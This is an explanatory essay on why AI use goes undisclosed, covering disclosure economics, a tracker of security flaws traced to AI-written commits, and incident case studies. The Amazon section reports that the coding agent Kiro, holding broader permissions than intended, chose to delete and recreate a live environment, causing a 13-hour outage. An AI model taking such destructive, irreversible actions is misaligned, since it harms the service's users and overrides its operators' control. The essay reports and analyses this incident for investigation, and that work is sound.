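In Wu and colleagues' model, a creator compares the value of labelled work with the average result of hiding, weighted by the chance of getting caught. With their example values of β = 0.6 for the detection rate and k = 0.8, and with v set to 1 and no penalty, the creator should disclose only if viewers value labelled work at more than 77% of its unlabelled worth. A penalty of 0.2 lowers that threshold to 54%. The model assumes that detection succeeds more than half the time, which is optimistic for a lightly edited paper. If the detection rate were 10% and there were no penalty, the threshold would be 98%, so even a very small loss of trust would make hiding the better choice.

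Wu and colleagues also find that the platform's best penalty falls to zero once AI content becomes valuable enough, because punishing creators then costs the platform more than it gains. Enforcement could therefore weaken even if attitudes to honesty stay the same. This result depends on the platform earning a share of the creators' revenue, which courts and journals don't do.

A theory in which everyone weighs the risk of getting caught leaves out people who disclose because they think they should, and people who have never heard of the rule. The economists who disclosed AI use in working papers faced no journal sanction for failing to do so, and some Linux contributors left out the disclosure tag only because they didn't know about it.

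### Why readers don't treat silence as an admission

Economic theory offers a reason to expect much more disclosure. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that sellers have a strong incentive to reveal the quality of their products, because sensible buyers will assume the worst about a seller who says nothing. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) calls this an "unraveling" of silence.

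If three sellers have products worth 10, 6 and 2, and none of them reveals their quality, buyers will pay the average, 6. The seller with the best product can get more by proving its quality. The average of the other two is then 4, so the seller with the middle product also gains by proving its quality. Buyers can then infer that the remaining seller is silent because its product is the worst.

In a hypothetical set of 100 papers, 60 were written without AI and 40 with it. Readers value a paper at 10 if they know its author didn't use AI, and at 6 if they know the author did. If every author stays silent, readers value each paper at the average, 8.4. The 60 non-users would like to prove that they didn't use AI. If they could, readers would know that the 40 silent papers were written with AI, and their authors would lose nothing by admitting it.

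But non-users can't prove they didn't use AI, because someone who did can also write "I did not use AI". Papers that don't disclose AI use therefore remain a mixture worth 8.4, while an author who discloses it drops to 6. Grossman and Milgrom's result doesn't apply here because it requires that people with good news can prove it. An admission of AI use is easier to believe, since few people would invent one, but the authors who could make one benefit from staying silent.

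People often stay silent even when they could prove what they disclose. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) notes that when nutrition labels are voluntary, producers of healthy food tend to use them while producers of less healthy food often don't.

The theory also depends on readers being suspicious, and Zhu and Molnar's experiment suggests that many people are not. Participants who received no information about AI judged the sender of an email about as favourably as those who knew that a person had written it (d = 0.07). Those told that AI might have written it, but not whether it had, gave lower ratings, but only as low as one would expect if they put the chance of AI authorship at about 19%. Molnar's *Most people do not realize* covers two experiments with more than 1,300 participants in all and reports that even people who write with AI themselves mostly don't consider that a message might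 be AI-generated. In the invented example, readers this trusting would value every paper without a disclosure at 10, and an author who disclosed would lose 4 units instead of 2.4.

In the University of Michigan's *People remain blissfully ignorant of AI use*, Molnar says that journal editors and teachers are probably harder to fool than someone reading a friend's email. He describes academia as a possible "bubble" in which suspicion of AI has become routine.

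Labelling some items may make the unlabelled ones seem more credible. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes research in which items without a credibility warning gained credibility when other items carried one. Wu and colleagues cite a study that found no such benefit for unlabelled misinformation, so it isn't clear how general the effect is. If it applies to AI disclosure, each author who discloses AI use makes the work of those who don't look slightly more human-written.

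### AI inside ordinary software

People may also fail to disclose because they don't think of what they did as using AI. Word processors, search engines and code editors now include language models, and older software raises the same problem. A commenter on the *Times Higher Education* article had used Dragon voice recognition for years because of a disability. They would resent having it classed with ChatGPT, but couldn't see how to avoid that, since it is also a form of AI.

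Mirończuk describes a scheme by Resnik and Hosseini that makes disclosure mandatory only if the use of AI is "intentional and substantial". Disclosure is optional for tasks such as editing or finding references, and unnecessary for phrase suggestions and for models embedded in larger systems. The exemption for embedded models covers dictation software, but it could also cover a code editor that writes whole functions, so people would still need to judge what is substantial. Researchers interviewed for the DAISY study asked for "a clear threshold", and one thought disclosure might not apply "because I'm not asking it to create anything".

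Most of the declarations in medicine and computer science report help with writing, which is among the most borderline uses of AI. If unclear thresholds were the main cause of nondisclosure, people would leave out borderline uses and report the obvious ones. Editing is also the most common use, however, so the declarations don't rule out that explanation. But confusion about thresholds can't explain why a Canadian lawyer admitted using an AI research tool only after four directions from the court.

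### When nearly everyone uses AI

Readers learn a lot from a disclosure of AI use if 10% of authors use AI, but very little if 95% do. *Inspired or entitled?*, a study of how people react to colleagues' AI-assisted work, similarly argues that using AI tools reveals less about a person as the tools become standard.

The Microsoft engineers may have seen little danger in disclosing their AI use, but not much reason to disclose it either. Almost all of them (97.8%) used AI to generate code, and their average comfort with disclosing it was 6.17 on a 7-point scale, but they were somewhat less keen for others to know.

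However, when AI use is common, only the bare statement that AI was used becomes uninformative. Even if every programmer uses AI, a reviewer still benefits from knowing that AI wrote the encryption code and that nobody has tested it. The identical statements in 95 conference papers would have been just as uninformative if AI use were rare.

This explanation also predicts that people will disclose less as AI spreads. So far, the figures for journals and working papers show disclosure rising, though it may still fall where nearly everyone uses AI.

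### "Just a tool"

Some people argue that the tool doesn't matter because the author is responsible for the result. A false claim does the same harm whether a person or a model wrote it, and nobody discloses using a spell checker. New York's court rule and the European exemption for reviewed news text rest on similar reasoning.

Most readers reject the argument that AI is "just a tool" that needs no disclosure, at least about news. Among Toff and Simon's participants who saw no label, 81% wanted an alert, while 15% chose the answer that they didn't need to know how a newsroom used AI "as long as they stand by their reporting". At work, according to the Fuqua School of Business, Reif and colleagues found that observers judged AI users more harshly than people who used other software or asked a colleague for help. People who make the "just a tool" argument may be sincere, but it also suits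 those who expect to lose by disclosing.

The argument that responsibility makes disclosure unnecessary is fairly strong for corrected grammar, because readers can judge the sentences for themselves. It is much weaker for work they can't inspect, because knowing who is responsible for an error doesn't help anyone find it. Scientists are responsible for their measurements, but they still name the instrument so that others can find the affected studies if it turns out to be faulty. Mirończuk similarly wants authors to document the use of a model to write analysis code or produce synthetic data, because that use is relevant to the method.

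### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation implies a different remedy, so a journal could test them by randomly giving authors different versions of its submission form.

| If people stay silent because | Disclosure should rise if the journal |
|---|---|
| They fear a penalty | Hides the answers from editors and reviewers until it has made a decision |
| They don't expect to be caught | Announces random checks of drafts and chat logs |
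| They don't know what counts | Lists specific tasks, with examples |
| They think a bare statement is uninformative | Asks what AI did and explains who will use the answer |
| They think the tool is irrelevant | Asks a direct question instead of inviting a voluntary statement |

With random assignment, the groups should contain about the same share of AI users, so a large difference in disclosure would come from the form. The journal could make that comparison without an AI detector. To find out how many users don't disclose under any version of the form, it would also need some authors to write in software that logs their AI use, although those who know they are being logged may be unusually honest.

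Surveys can help show whether people don't disclose AI use out of shame or confusion. Someone who is ashamed will report less AI use for themselves than for their peers, as the students did. Someone who doesn't know whether dictation software counts as AI use should be equally unsure about their own use and their peers'.

The existing figures are only suggestive. The private BMJ form produced far less disclosure than the public statements in ICLR papers, whereas one might expect the opposite if fear were the main reason people do not disclose. But the two fields differ, and medical authors may fear an editor, who sees the form and decides whether to publish, more than any later reader.

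### Will the penalty shrink?

In Acar and colleagues' experiment, the penalty came almost entirely from engineers who had not adopted AI themselves. Butler and colleagues report that the penalty was d = 0.46 among non-adopters and 0.02 among adopters, when 41% of the engineers had adopted AI. If those two penalties stayed the same while adoption rose to the 97.8% found at Microsoft, the average penalty would fall to about 0.03. Butler and colleagues' own estimate of 0.07 is statistically consistent with that.

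The projection assumes that late adopters of AI will come to judge it as early adopters do. They may not, particularly if they use it only because an employer insists. Early adopters may have approved of AI before they used it, in which case using it did not change their judgment.

Schilke and Reimann's follow-up gives another reason to expect the trust penalty to decline. If disclosure reduces trust because using AI seems unusual, the penalty should shrink as AI becomes routine. An experiment with Airbnb profiles, described in the face-evaluation study, is consistent with this. Participants trusted identical profiles less when they thought AI had written them, but only if they believed they were looking at a mixture of human and AI profiles.

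Other results suggest that the penalty will last. Reimann told Ober that trust fell even among people who knew AI well and used it often. Butler and colleagues report that the penalty in the 2025 series was smaller among people who favour technology but did not disappear. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* describes 16 creative writing experiments with 27,000 people, in which nothing the researchers tried reliably reduced the penalty. Those experiments ended in June 2024, when far fewer people used AI. Readers may also keep caring who wrote a story long after they stop caring who wrote a script.

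The most direct test would be to repeat the same experiment with the same kind of people over several years, but nobody seems to have done this. Another test is possible at workplaces like Microsoft. If engineers there lose nothing by disclosing AI use and still leave it out of their commit messages when no tool adds it for them, fear of a penalty can't be the reason.

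## Security flaws in AI-written code: what tracing them requires

Investigators can usually find the faulty code behind a security flaw in published software long before they know how it got there. To learn whether an AI tool wrote it, they have to trace it back through the project's history and rely on whatever label the developer or the tool left at the time. Vibe Security Radar, a public tracker run by a security lab at the Georgia Institute of Technology, does this for published flaws from May 2025 onwards. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* quotes its founder, Hanqing Zhao, as saying that everyone calls AI code insecure but nobody was counting real cases.

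### From a security notice to an AI signature

The tracker starts with security advisories, which are public notices that describe a flaw. Many have a number in the CVE list (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the standard catalogue of such flaws. The tracker's software downloads advisories in bulk from several databases and takes each one through four steps:

1. It looks for the commit that fixed the flaw. Many advisories link to the fix, and for the rest the software searches GitHub for commits that mention the advisory's number.
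2. It lists the lines that the fix changed and uses a standard command, "git blame", to find the commit that last touched each of them. That earlier commit is the suspect.
3. It checks the suspect commit for signs of 40 AI tools, such as a co-author trailer, a bot's email address or a stock phrase in the message. It ignores older bots that only update components or run tests.
4. A language model reads the fix to work out what the flaw was, then judges whether the AI-labelled commit caused it or merely touched the same file.

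The project's code repository, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, describes two refinements. After a squash merge, the software requests the original commits from GitHub, which may still carry an AI credit. The language model's initial screening has a precision of about 80%, so an AI agent then examines the repository in more depth.

The second step can fail for any investigator. If the fix adds a missing check and changes no existing line, there is no old line to trace. If somebody re-indented the faulty line last year, "git blame" returns the re-indenting commit. *MAS-SZZ* (2026) describes a method in which language models identify the cause of the flaw and the statements responsible before tracing those statements back. It beat the best standard method by up to 65% on F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and false matches. Since F1 can't exceed 1, the standard method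 can't have scored much above 0.6 on the test with the largest gain.

### 78 confirmed cases

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* lists 78 flaws linked to AI-written code between 1 May 2025 and 24 March 2026, including 43 of high or critical severity. It had scanned 46,831 advisories but found a fix for only 24%, or about 11,200. It could not trace the flaws in the rest, whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

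The monthly count of security flaws traced to AI-written code rose from six in January 2026 to 15 in February and 35 in March. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* reports that the tracker found only about 18 cases in 2025. Some of the increase may come from developers switching to tools that sign their work. The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* reports that Claude Code accounted for 27 of the March cases and Copilot for four. Zhao told Infosecurity Magazine that Claude Code leads mostly because it "always leaves a signature", unlike Copilot's inline suggestions. These counts therefore don't show which tool writes safer code.

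The project describes its numbers as a strict lower bound. When the count stood at 74, Zhao estimated that the true number was five to ten times that, or roughly 400 to 700. He based this on projects such as OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent with more than 300 security advisories. According to Zhao, its developers relied heavily on AI but removed most of the traces, so his team could confirm only about 20 cases.

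The estimate is an informed guess. OpenClaw is an extreme case, since few projects both use AI so heavily and strip the labels. Nobody knows how many of its 300 flaws came from AI. "Strict" is also a little too strong, because the project itself warns that some of the confirmed cases may be wrong. But missing labels probably cause far more errors than wrongly blaming AI does.

Zhao also warned The Register against reading the count as a ratio. If AI had caused only 74 of some 50,000 flaws, while Claude Code alone appeared in over 4% of public commits on GitHub, AI code would be implausibly safe. He attributes the low number to blind spots in detection. That is surely part of the explanation, but a flaw published in 2026 may predate coding agents, and the advisories without a known fix shouldn't be in the total. The count is too incomplete to show whether AI code is more or less secure than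 human code.

### What an investigator needs to know

One of the flaws on the dashboard, CVE-2026-32021, affected OpenClaw's connection to the messaging service Feishu. The program was supposed to accept messages only from approved people. It compared the approved list with senders' display names as well as their fixed IDs, so an attacker could get in by adopting an approved ID as a display name. The tracker attributes the flaw to Claude Code. Someone who wanted to know how it happened, and whether it had happened elsewhere, would have five questions:

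| Question | Record that answers it | What remains without the record |
|---|---|---|
| Which tool and model version wrote this? | A label on the commit, or a log of the coding session | Guesses from the style of the code |
| What did the developer ask for? | The prompts | Finished code that could fit many requests |
| Who reviewed it? | Review trailers and the pull request page | The name of the person who committed it |
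| What else did the same model write? | Labels in a standard form across many projects | A search of all code for the same mistake |
| How often does such code fail compared with human code? | Labels on all AI-assisted code, faulty or not | A comparison that counts hidden AI work as human |

The dashboard names the tool but not the model version, so it answers only half of the first question. It also lists CVE-2026-31998, a flaw in OpenClaw's connection to another chat service that let everyone in when the list of approved users was empty. Both flaws concern lists of approved people, and the dashboard attributes both to Claude Code. If the same model version wrote both, its other access checks deserve attention, but the dashboard doesn't show whether it did.

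Tool providers could often supply the missing details. Only they have data on which suggestions a developer accepted, according to Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2025) in *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software*. The researchers consider AI code "virtually impossible" to tell from human code without such context. They searched 14,785 established GitHub projects in 2024 for statements that ChatGPT or Copilot had produced some of the content, and found 1,292 in 156 projects. A thousand of these came from one project, which reused Copilot's descriptions of changes as commit messages. Their counting rules also covered commits that deleted an earlier note about AI. Such a note survives in the project's history, but an investigator who reads only the current code may miss it.

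Finished code looks the same whether the developer asked for the faulty behaviour or the model introduced it, but the prompt can show which happened. If the developer of the Feishu connection asked for people to be approved by name, the model followed the request, but if the developer asked for a secure list, the model made the mistake.

Session logs can also reveal AI use that the commit history doesn't. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined 205 projects whose developers had recorded sessions with AI tools. In 117 of them, the history contained no AI-authored commits. Some developers may have kept nothing the AI produced, and half of the projects had eight or fewer recorded sessions, so this figure doesn't measure concealment. But an auditor with only the commits would have had no reason to ask about AI in those 117 projects.

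Review records also need careful reading, because a name on a review shows who approved the code but not what they believed about it. The maintainer who accepted Sasha Levin's AI-written kernel patch, for example, thought Levin had written it.

Labels can be false as well as missing. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), a study of the commits that security advisories cite, notes that Git relies on developers to identify themselves and that a tool can share a person's name. Some of the commits that Khosravani and Mockus matched to the name Claude came from people called Claude. However, a specific label is usually right. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) checked a random sample of 100 commits attributed to AI, and all 99 that its researchers could verify were correct. An investigator must still check which commit has the label, because AI agents also write security fixes, and a label on the fix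 is not evidence of who wrote the flaw.

### A release with 706 labels

Suppose a release has 14,120 commits, and 706 of them have a tag that discloses AI help. These numbers are close to those for the Linux kernel's first 7.2 test version. If AI helped with 30% of the commits, or 4,236, the tags identify one in six of those, and the other 3,530 look like human work.

Suppose a security team discovers that one model often writes code that doesn't check the length of incoming data. Suppose also that the model helped with a quarter of the AI-assisted commits, or 1,059, and that developers tagged its work as often as other models' work. If the tags name the model, the team can use them to find about 177 of those commits, perhaps a large enough sample to recognise the mistake elsewhere, but not the other 882.

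If the tags say only "LLM", as the kernel's have since its developers objected to advertising AI companies, the team has to check all 706 tagged commits. It spends three-quarters of that work on other models' code, and the same 882 commits remain hidden. To be sure of finding every affected commit, the team would have to check all 14,120, whether or not the tags name the model.

### When hidden AI work counts as human

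Researchers who compare AI and human code usually treat commits with an AI label as AI work and everything else as human. The same release shows what can go wrong. Suppose that 3% of AI-assisted commits introduce a flaw and only 1% of the others do (again invented figures):

| Commits | Number | With a flaw | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted, tagged | 706 | 21 | 3.0% |
| AI-assisted, untagged | 3,530 | 106 | 3.0% |
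| No AI help | 9,884 | 99 | 1.0% |
| All untagged commits | 13,414 | 205 | 1.5% |

A researcher who can see only the tags compares 3.0% with 1.5% and concludes that AI code is twice as likely to be flawed, when it is three times as likely. The AI figure is correct, but the human figure is too high because it includes untagged AI code. As long as the tagged commits are typical of AI work, missing tags make the two groups look more alike, so they would also hide part of AI code's advantage if it were safer.

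Tagged commits may not be representative of all AI-assisted commits, because developers who disclose AI use may also test their code more carefully. If only 1% of the tagged commits had a flaw, and AI-assisted commits as a whole still had 127 flaws, the untagged AI work would contain about 120 of them. A researcher who counted untagged commits as human would find a rate of 1.0% for AI and 1.6% for humans, and conclude that AI code was safer. The bias can therefore reverse the measured difference as well as shrink it, and a larger sample wouldn't help.

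Existing studies disagree. Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, compared code by human developers with code from ChatGPT and two other models, so they knew who wrote what without labels. The AI code was simpler but contained more high-risk security flaws. Khosravani and Mockus relied on labels in real projects and found signs of the opposite. Developers reversed 1.1% of commits credited to Claude Code and 1.6% of human commits in the same projects. However, commits by another agent, OpenHands, fared worse than human ones.

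Khosravani and Mockus also looked at the last change made to a file before a person fixed a bug in it. That change came from Claude Code only a third as often as its share of commits would predict. Randomly missing labels can't explain this, because they would reduce Claude Code's apparent share of commits and of these earlier changes by the same factor. But the measure includes only bug fixes without an AI credit, so if developers ask the agent to repair the files it wrote, those repairs don't count and its code looks more reliable than it is. The collection also lacks many recent commits, and Khosravani and Mockus treat this result as their weakest evidence on quality.

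The two studies also differ in ways unrelated to labels. A developer, and perhaps a reviewer, has usually looked over a published commit, but not code taken straight from a model. The models in the earlier study are also well out of date. Missing labels may be one reason for the disagreement, but no one can say how much they contribute without knowing who wrote the unlabelled code.

Late disclosure can also affect studies that follow a project over time. Xiao and colleagues took a project's first mention of AI as the approximate date its developers started using it, and found no general rise afterwards in how much code developers rewrote soon after it was written. If some developers had been using AI for months before they mentioned it, the "before" period already contained AI code, and a real change would be harder to see.

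### Does it matter who wrote the flaw?

A security flaw needs the same repair whether a person or a model wrote the code. OpenClaw's developers had to make the program compare fixed IDs, and users had to install the new version. Neither task required knowing that Claude Code was involved, and its involvement didn't make the flaw more dangerous. Some precautions don't depend on a label either. Zhao advises developers to review AI code as they would a junior colleague's, especially where it handles input or checks identity. A team that reviews all its code this way doesn't need to know which parts AI wrote.

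Authorship matters more when the team looks for the same mistake elsewhere. If a person wrote the flaw, Git can list everything else that person committed to the project. A model's work is committed under thousands of developers' names, and Zhao expects the same model to repeat the same bugs in many projects. He warns that an attacker who finds one of these bug patterns can scan thousands of repositories for it.

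Defenders can run the same scan without knowing who wrote the code, as long as the mistake has a recognisable form, such as a comparison with a display name. A missing check is much harder to search for. Zhao gives the example of an agent that builds a whole feature without checking who is using it, which he calls a design flaw rather than a typo. No single line is wrong, so a scanner may find nothing to match. A list of the features that the same model built would at least give a reviewer a place to start.

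The repair also does nothing to prevent the next flaw. The same faulty line, with the same one-line fix, can have different causes that call for different responses. If the developer's request was careless, the project can change its instructions. If the request was sound and the model got it wrong, the provider needs to know, and so do other projects that use the model. If a reviewer approved the code believing an experienced colleague had written it, the project may need a stricter disclosure rule.

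## Investigations that learned of AI use late or could not settle it

Anyone can read the history of an open-source project, even if its AI labels are missing. But when the faulty work is a consultant's report, a court order or a change to a company's servers, the drafts, prompts and logs usually stay with the people who made the mistake. In 2025, an Australian government department and a US Senate committee learned that AI had helped produce faulty documents only after the errors had been found. In early 2026, Amazon and the press disagreed about how much AI had contributed to several outages, and outsiders still can't settle the question.

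### The records an inquiry needs

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan divide the causes of an incident into three kinds. System factors come from the way developers built the AI, such as its training data or standing instructions. Contextual factors come from the particular task, including the tools and information available for it. Cognitive errors are faults in the AI's behaviour, such as overlooking an input or choosing a harmful action. The term doesn't imply that the AI thinks as a person does. One incident can have causes of all three kinds, and an investigator needs different records to test for each:

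| Record | What it contains | What it can help settle |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Prompts, material the model read, its written reasoning, its actions and their times | What people asked for and what the AI did |
| System documentation | The exact model version, its settings and recent changes | Whether a design choice contributed, and how to rerun the task |
| Tool information | The tools the AI could use, its permissions and any errors | Whether it had too much access or poor information |

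A disclosure of AI use contains very little of the information an investigator needs, but it lets the investigator ask for the records before they are deleted. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025, and some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing. The paper's framework is for agents that act on their own, but the same records would help explain an invented quotation in a document.

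### Deloitte Australia's report

In December 2024 the Australian employment department hired Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the system it uses to penalise jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 July | A department official lists broken links in the draft's footnotes |
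| 4 July | Deloitte's final report |
| 22 August | A journalist tells the department that some cited works don't exist |
| 2 September | Deloitte tells the finance department that AI probably contributed to the errors |
| 8 September | The employment department asks for the final payment back |
| 26 September | Deloitte supplies a corrected report that mentions AI |
| October | News of a partial refund, and an apology from Deloitte's chief executive |

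The journalist had heard from Christopher Rudge, an academic who noticed the errors. One citation, for example, credited the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford with a book she had never written. Deloitte replied the same day, without mentioning AI, that the errors were limited to the footnotes and reference list, according to emails and letters that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations later released.

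That assurance was wrong. Five days later the journalist asked about a quotation from a judge in *Amato*, a case about a welfare debt. The court's order did not contain the quotation, or even the two paragraphs the report cited for it. Some of Deloitte's corrections were also odd. For example, it replaced a nonexistent article on social security law with a real one by the same author about Australia's information commissioner. If the argument could stay the same after that change, it may never have depended on the source.

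The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations learned about the role of AI from Deloitte's letter to the finance department. In a reply that the department also released, deputy secretary Tania Rishniw said it had agreed to the use of AI to analyse computer code. Deloitte had also used AI to complete and format citations and to summarise a legal case, and it now thought this had probably contributed to the errors. Rishniw wrote that Deloitte had "at no point" told her department about this. She asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of A$97,587.11, partly because it acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI.

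The corrected report was the first version to tell readers about AI, but its statement was misleading. According to RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025), the statement described a tool based on GPT-4o that ran on the department's own cloud account. Rudge called this a "confession" and took it as proof that AI had invented the references. But Deloitte's covering letter described the statement as a record of the agreed use of AI, which was code analysis, and didn't mention adding anything about citations. Readers therefore learned about the use that the client had approved, while Deloitte blamed the errors on a different use. Rudge was probably right that AI caused the errors, but the statement he relied on covered only the approved use.

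The department hosted the code-analysis tool, so it could probably obtain those logs. Deloitte was the obvious source for the prompts behind the citations and the case summary. It also reviewed what had gone wrong, under its own chief risk officer, and reported that its findings and recommendations still stood. The published letters don't show what its staff asked the AI to do, or whether they used it on other passages.

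If Deloitte had disclosed the second use with the draft, the department could have looked up Crawford's book in a library catalogue and compared the *Amato* summary with the court's order. Three days before the final report, an official was testing links and had found broken ones in 11 footnotes. Most of the broken links contained a stray space, so it was reasonable to treat them as formatting problems. Disclosure that AI had completed the citations would have given the official a reason to ask whether the sources existed.

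After publication, the department checked the references one by one and marked several "Unable to find". It still accepted a reference whose web address ended in three copies of the department's domain name, each followed by "+2". ChatGPT shortens lists of web sources in much the same way, so the ending looks like text pasted from a chatbot.

The department got back about 22% of the contract's original value. Deloitte's chief executive, Joanne Gorton, wrote in her apology that staff had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes", but she did not mention AI either (Deloitte, 2025).

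### Two withdrawn court orders

In the summer of 2025, two federal judges in unrelated cases issued orders with serious errors. Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi named plaintiffs and defendants who were not parties to the case, misquoted a law and cited declarations by four people who had no connection to the case, according to MeriTalk. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey issued an order in June that contained invented quotations. Both judges withdrew their orders.

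The errors led to press reports and suspicions of AI use, but neither order disclosed to the parties that AI was involved. In October, Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked both judges about it. The committee announced the inquiry in *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings* and published the replies later that month with *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*.

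Both judges admitted that their staff had used generative AI to draft the orders. Fox News reports that they also wrote that the orders had skipped their chambers' usual review, and FedScoop adds that they blamed the orders' premature entry in the docket, the court's official list of filings in a case. Neals attributed the errors in his order to a law student intern, whose school, he wrote, strictly prohibited AI use in internships. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that he then banned his staff from using AI for research and drafting.

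The judges' admission of AI use is credible because it embarrassed them. Their account of how the orders got out deserves more caution because it places much of the fault with their staff. In a press release about a speech by Grassley, the Senate Judiciary Committee described the orders as ones "that the judges approved". Both accounts may be correct, since a judge can approve an order without the usual checks. Drafts, emails and the staff's prompts could show who read what before the orders went out, but those records belong to the judges' chambers, their staff and the AI providers.

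A withdrawn order no longer has legal effect, but anyone tracing an invented quotation still needs the original version. If a court replaces an order and removes the original from the public docket, outsiders must rely on copies that the parties or reporters saved. Keeping the original on the docket, clearly marked as withdrawn, would preserve the evidence without leaving lawyers in doubt about its status.

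Standing orders on AI cover people who file papers with a judge, so they wouldn't have required Wingate's or Neals's staff to disclose anything. Disclosure from the drafter to the judge might have helped most. Neals's intern had a strong reason not to tell him, since it would have meant admitting to breaking the school's rule. The judge's new ban adds to the problem because it gives anyone on his staff who uses AI another reason to hide it.

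### Amazon's disputed outages

In mid-December 2025 an outage interrupted Cost Explorer, which customers of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), use to track their spending. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* reported in February 2026 that the outage lasted 13 hours. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment".

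Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "not AI". It said an engineer's account had broader permissions than it should have, which could happen with any tool. The company called the outage extremely limited, saying it affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. Amazon has since required a second person to review access to live systems.

The two accounts partly overlap. Amazon didn't deny that Kiro was involved, and employees told the Financial Times that nobody had required the usual second approval. Under the framework in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, excessive access is a contextual factor, while deleting a working environment is a decision-making error by the agent. If the sources are right, both contributed to the outage, which would not have happened if Kiro had had narrower permissions or had chosen a less destructive fix. Amazon is right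 that a person with the same access could have caused the same outage, but that doesn't show whether a person would have chosen to delete the environment.

The newspaper also reported an earlier incident involving Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's AI tools. Amazon at first told the newspaper that user error was the cause "in both instances", then called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". An AWS spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. By then, the disagreement was only about which part of the company had the problem.

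A second dispute began in March, after Amazon's shopping site went down for nearly six hours. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quoted a briefing note for an internal meeting. The note described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among their characteristics, but did not identify the incidents. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the newspaper saw two versions of the note and that someone had removed the reference to AI before the meeting. CNBC also saw internal documents and reported the deletion (Fortune, 2026).

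Amazon answered that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools, and none involved AI-written code. In the incident involving AI tools, an engineer had followed bad advice that a tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, dates this reply to 11 March, three weeks after the first rebuttal.

| Question | Press reports | Amazon | What outsiders could confirm |
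|---|---|---|---|
| Did AI cause the December outage? | Kiro deleted the environment, according to unnamed sources | User error caused it, and AI's involvement was a coincidence | The outage happened, and Kiro was involved |
| Was there a second incident? | Yes, at AWS | Yes, but elsewhere in Amazon | An incident happened, but not its cause |
| Did AI contribute to the shopping site's outages? | A briefing note listed AI-assisted changes as a factor | One incident involved AI advice, and none involved AI-written code | Reporters saw the note, but it did not name the incidents |
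| Did Amazon require senior approval for AI-assisted changes? | Yes, according to the note | No | Only that the accounts conflict |

Both sides could be right about the shopping site. According to Roytburg, the note covered a pattern going back to the third quarter, while Amazon's denial covered a few outages within about a week. "AI-assisted changes" is also a broader category than "AI-written code". It includes changes made by an engineer who follows a chatbot's bad advice but types every command personally.

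The deletion from the note is also hard to interpret, because someone may have been correcting a mistake or removing an embarrassing conclusion. The document's editing history might show who did it and why, but Amazon controls that history, as well as the logs and the internal report on the December outage, which TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* says the company never shared publicly. Amazon also sells Kiro to other businesses, so it has a commercial interest in how people describe the cause. The unnamed employees may have had their own reasons to criticise AI, since some were sceptical of the company's push to use it.

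Even a complete record of these outages wouldn't show whether AI makes such failures more common. Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. When use is that widespread, some outages will follow AI-assisted changes by chance. Amazon told the newspaper that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but testing this would require recording AI use for all changes, including those that caused no trouble.

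A public incident database presents the dispute as if reporters had settled it. The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an AI-generated summary, says that Kiro made "unauthorized changes" and that its actions were central to at least two outages. The Financial Times had reported that engineers allowed Kiro's changes and that the earlier incident involved a different tool. The entry mentions Amazon's explanation, and the OECD warns that entries don't represent its official views. But Sidhu and colleagues describe how researchers use such databases to find patterns across many incidents, so mistakes like these can carry over into the researchers' results.

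### Would earlier disclosure have helped?

A disclosure that named the tasks done with AI would most likely have prevented harm in the Deloitte case. The department already knew that Deloitte was using AI, so a general statement would have added nothing. It needed to know that Deloitte had used AI for the citations and the case summary, which it could then have checked before accepting the report.

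The benefit of disclosure is less certain for the court orders. A note from the intern or clerk would have given the judge a reason to check every quotation, but only if the judge saw it before issuing the order. The usual review might have caught the errors without any disclosure, since anyone who knew the case should have noticed the wrong names.

The Amazon engineers who gave Kiro access already knew they were using AI. Narrower permissions or a second approval, unlike disclosure to customers, could have prevented the December outage.

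Earlier disclosure would also have saved time. Deloitte first told part of the government about AI 11 days after the journalist's first questions and two months after the final report. If the prompts had been stored for only 30 days, they would have been deleted before the journalist called. In the New Jersey case, more than three months passed between the order and the judge's confirmation. In the Amazon dispute, both sides accepted that AI was involved in the December outage, so a statement saying so would not have been enough. Publishing the internal report, with the agent's log and the engineer's permissions, could have settled much of the dispute.

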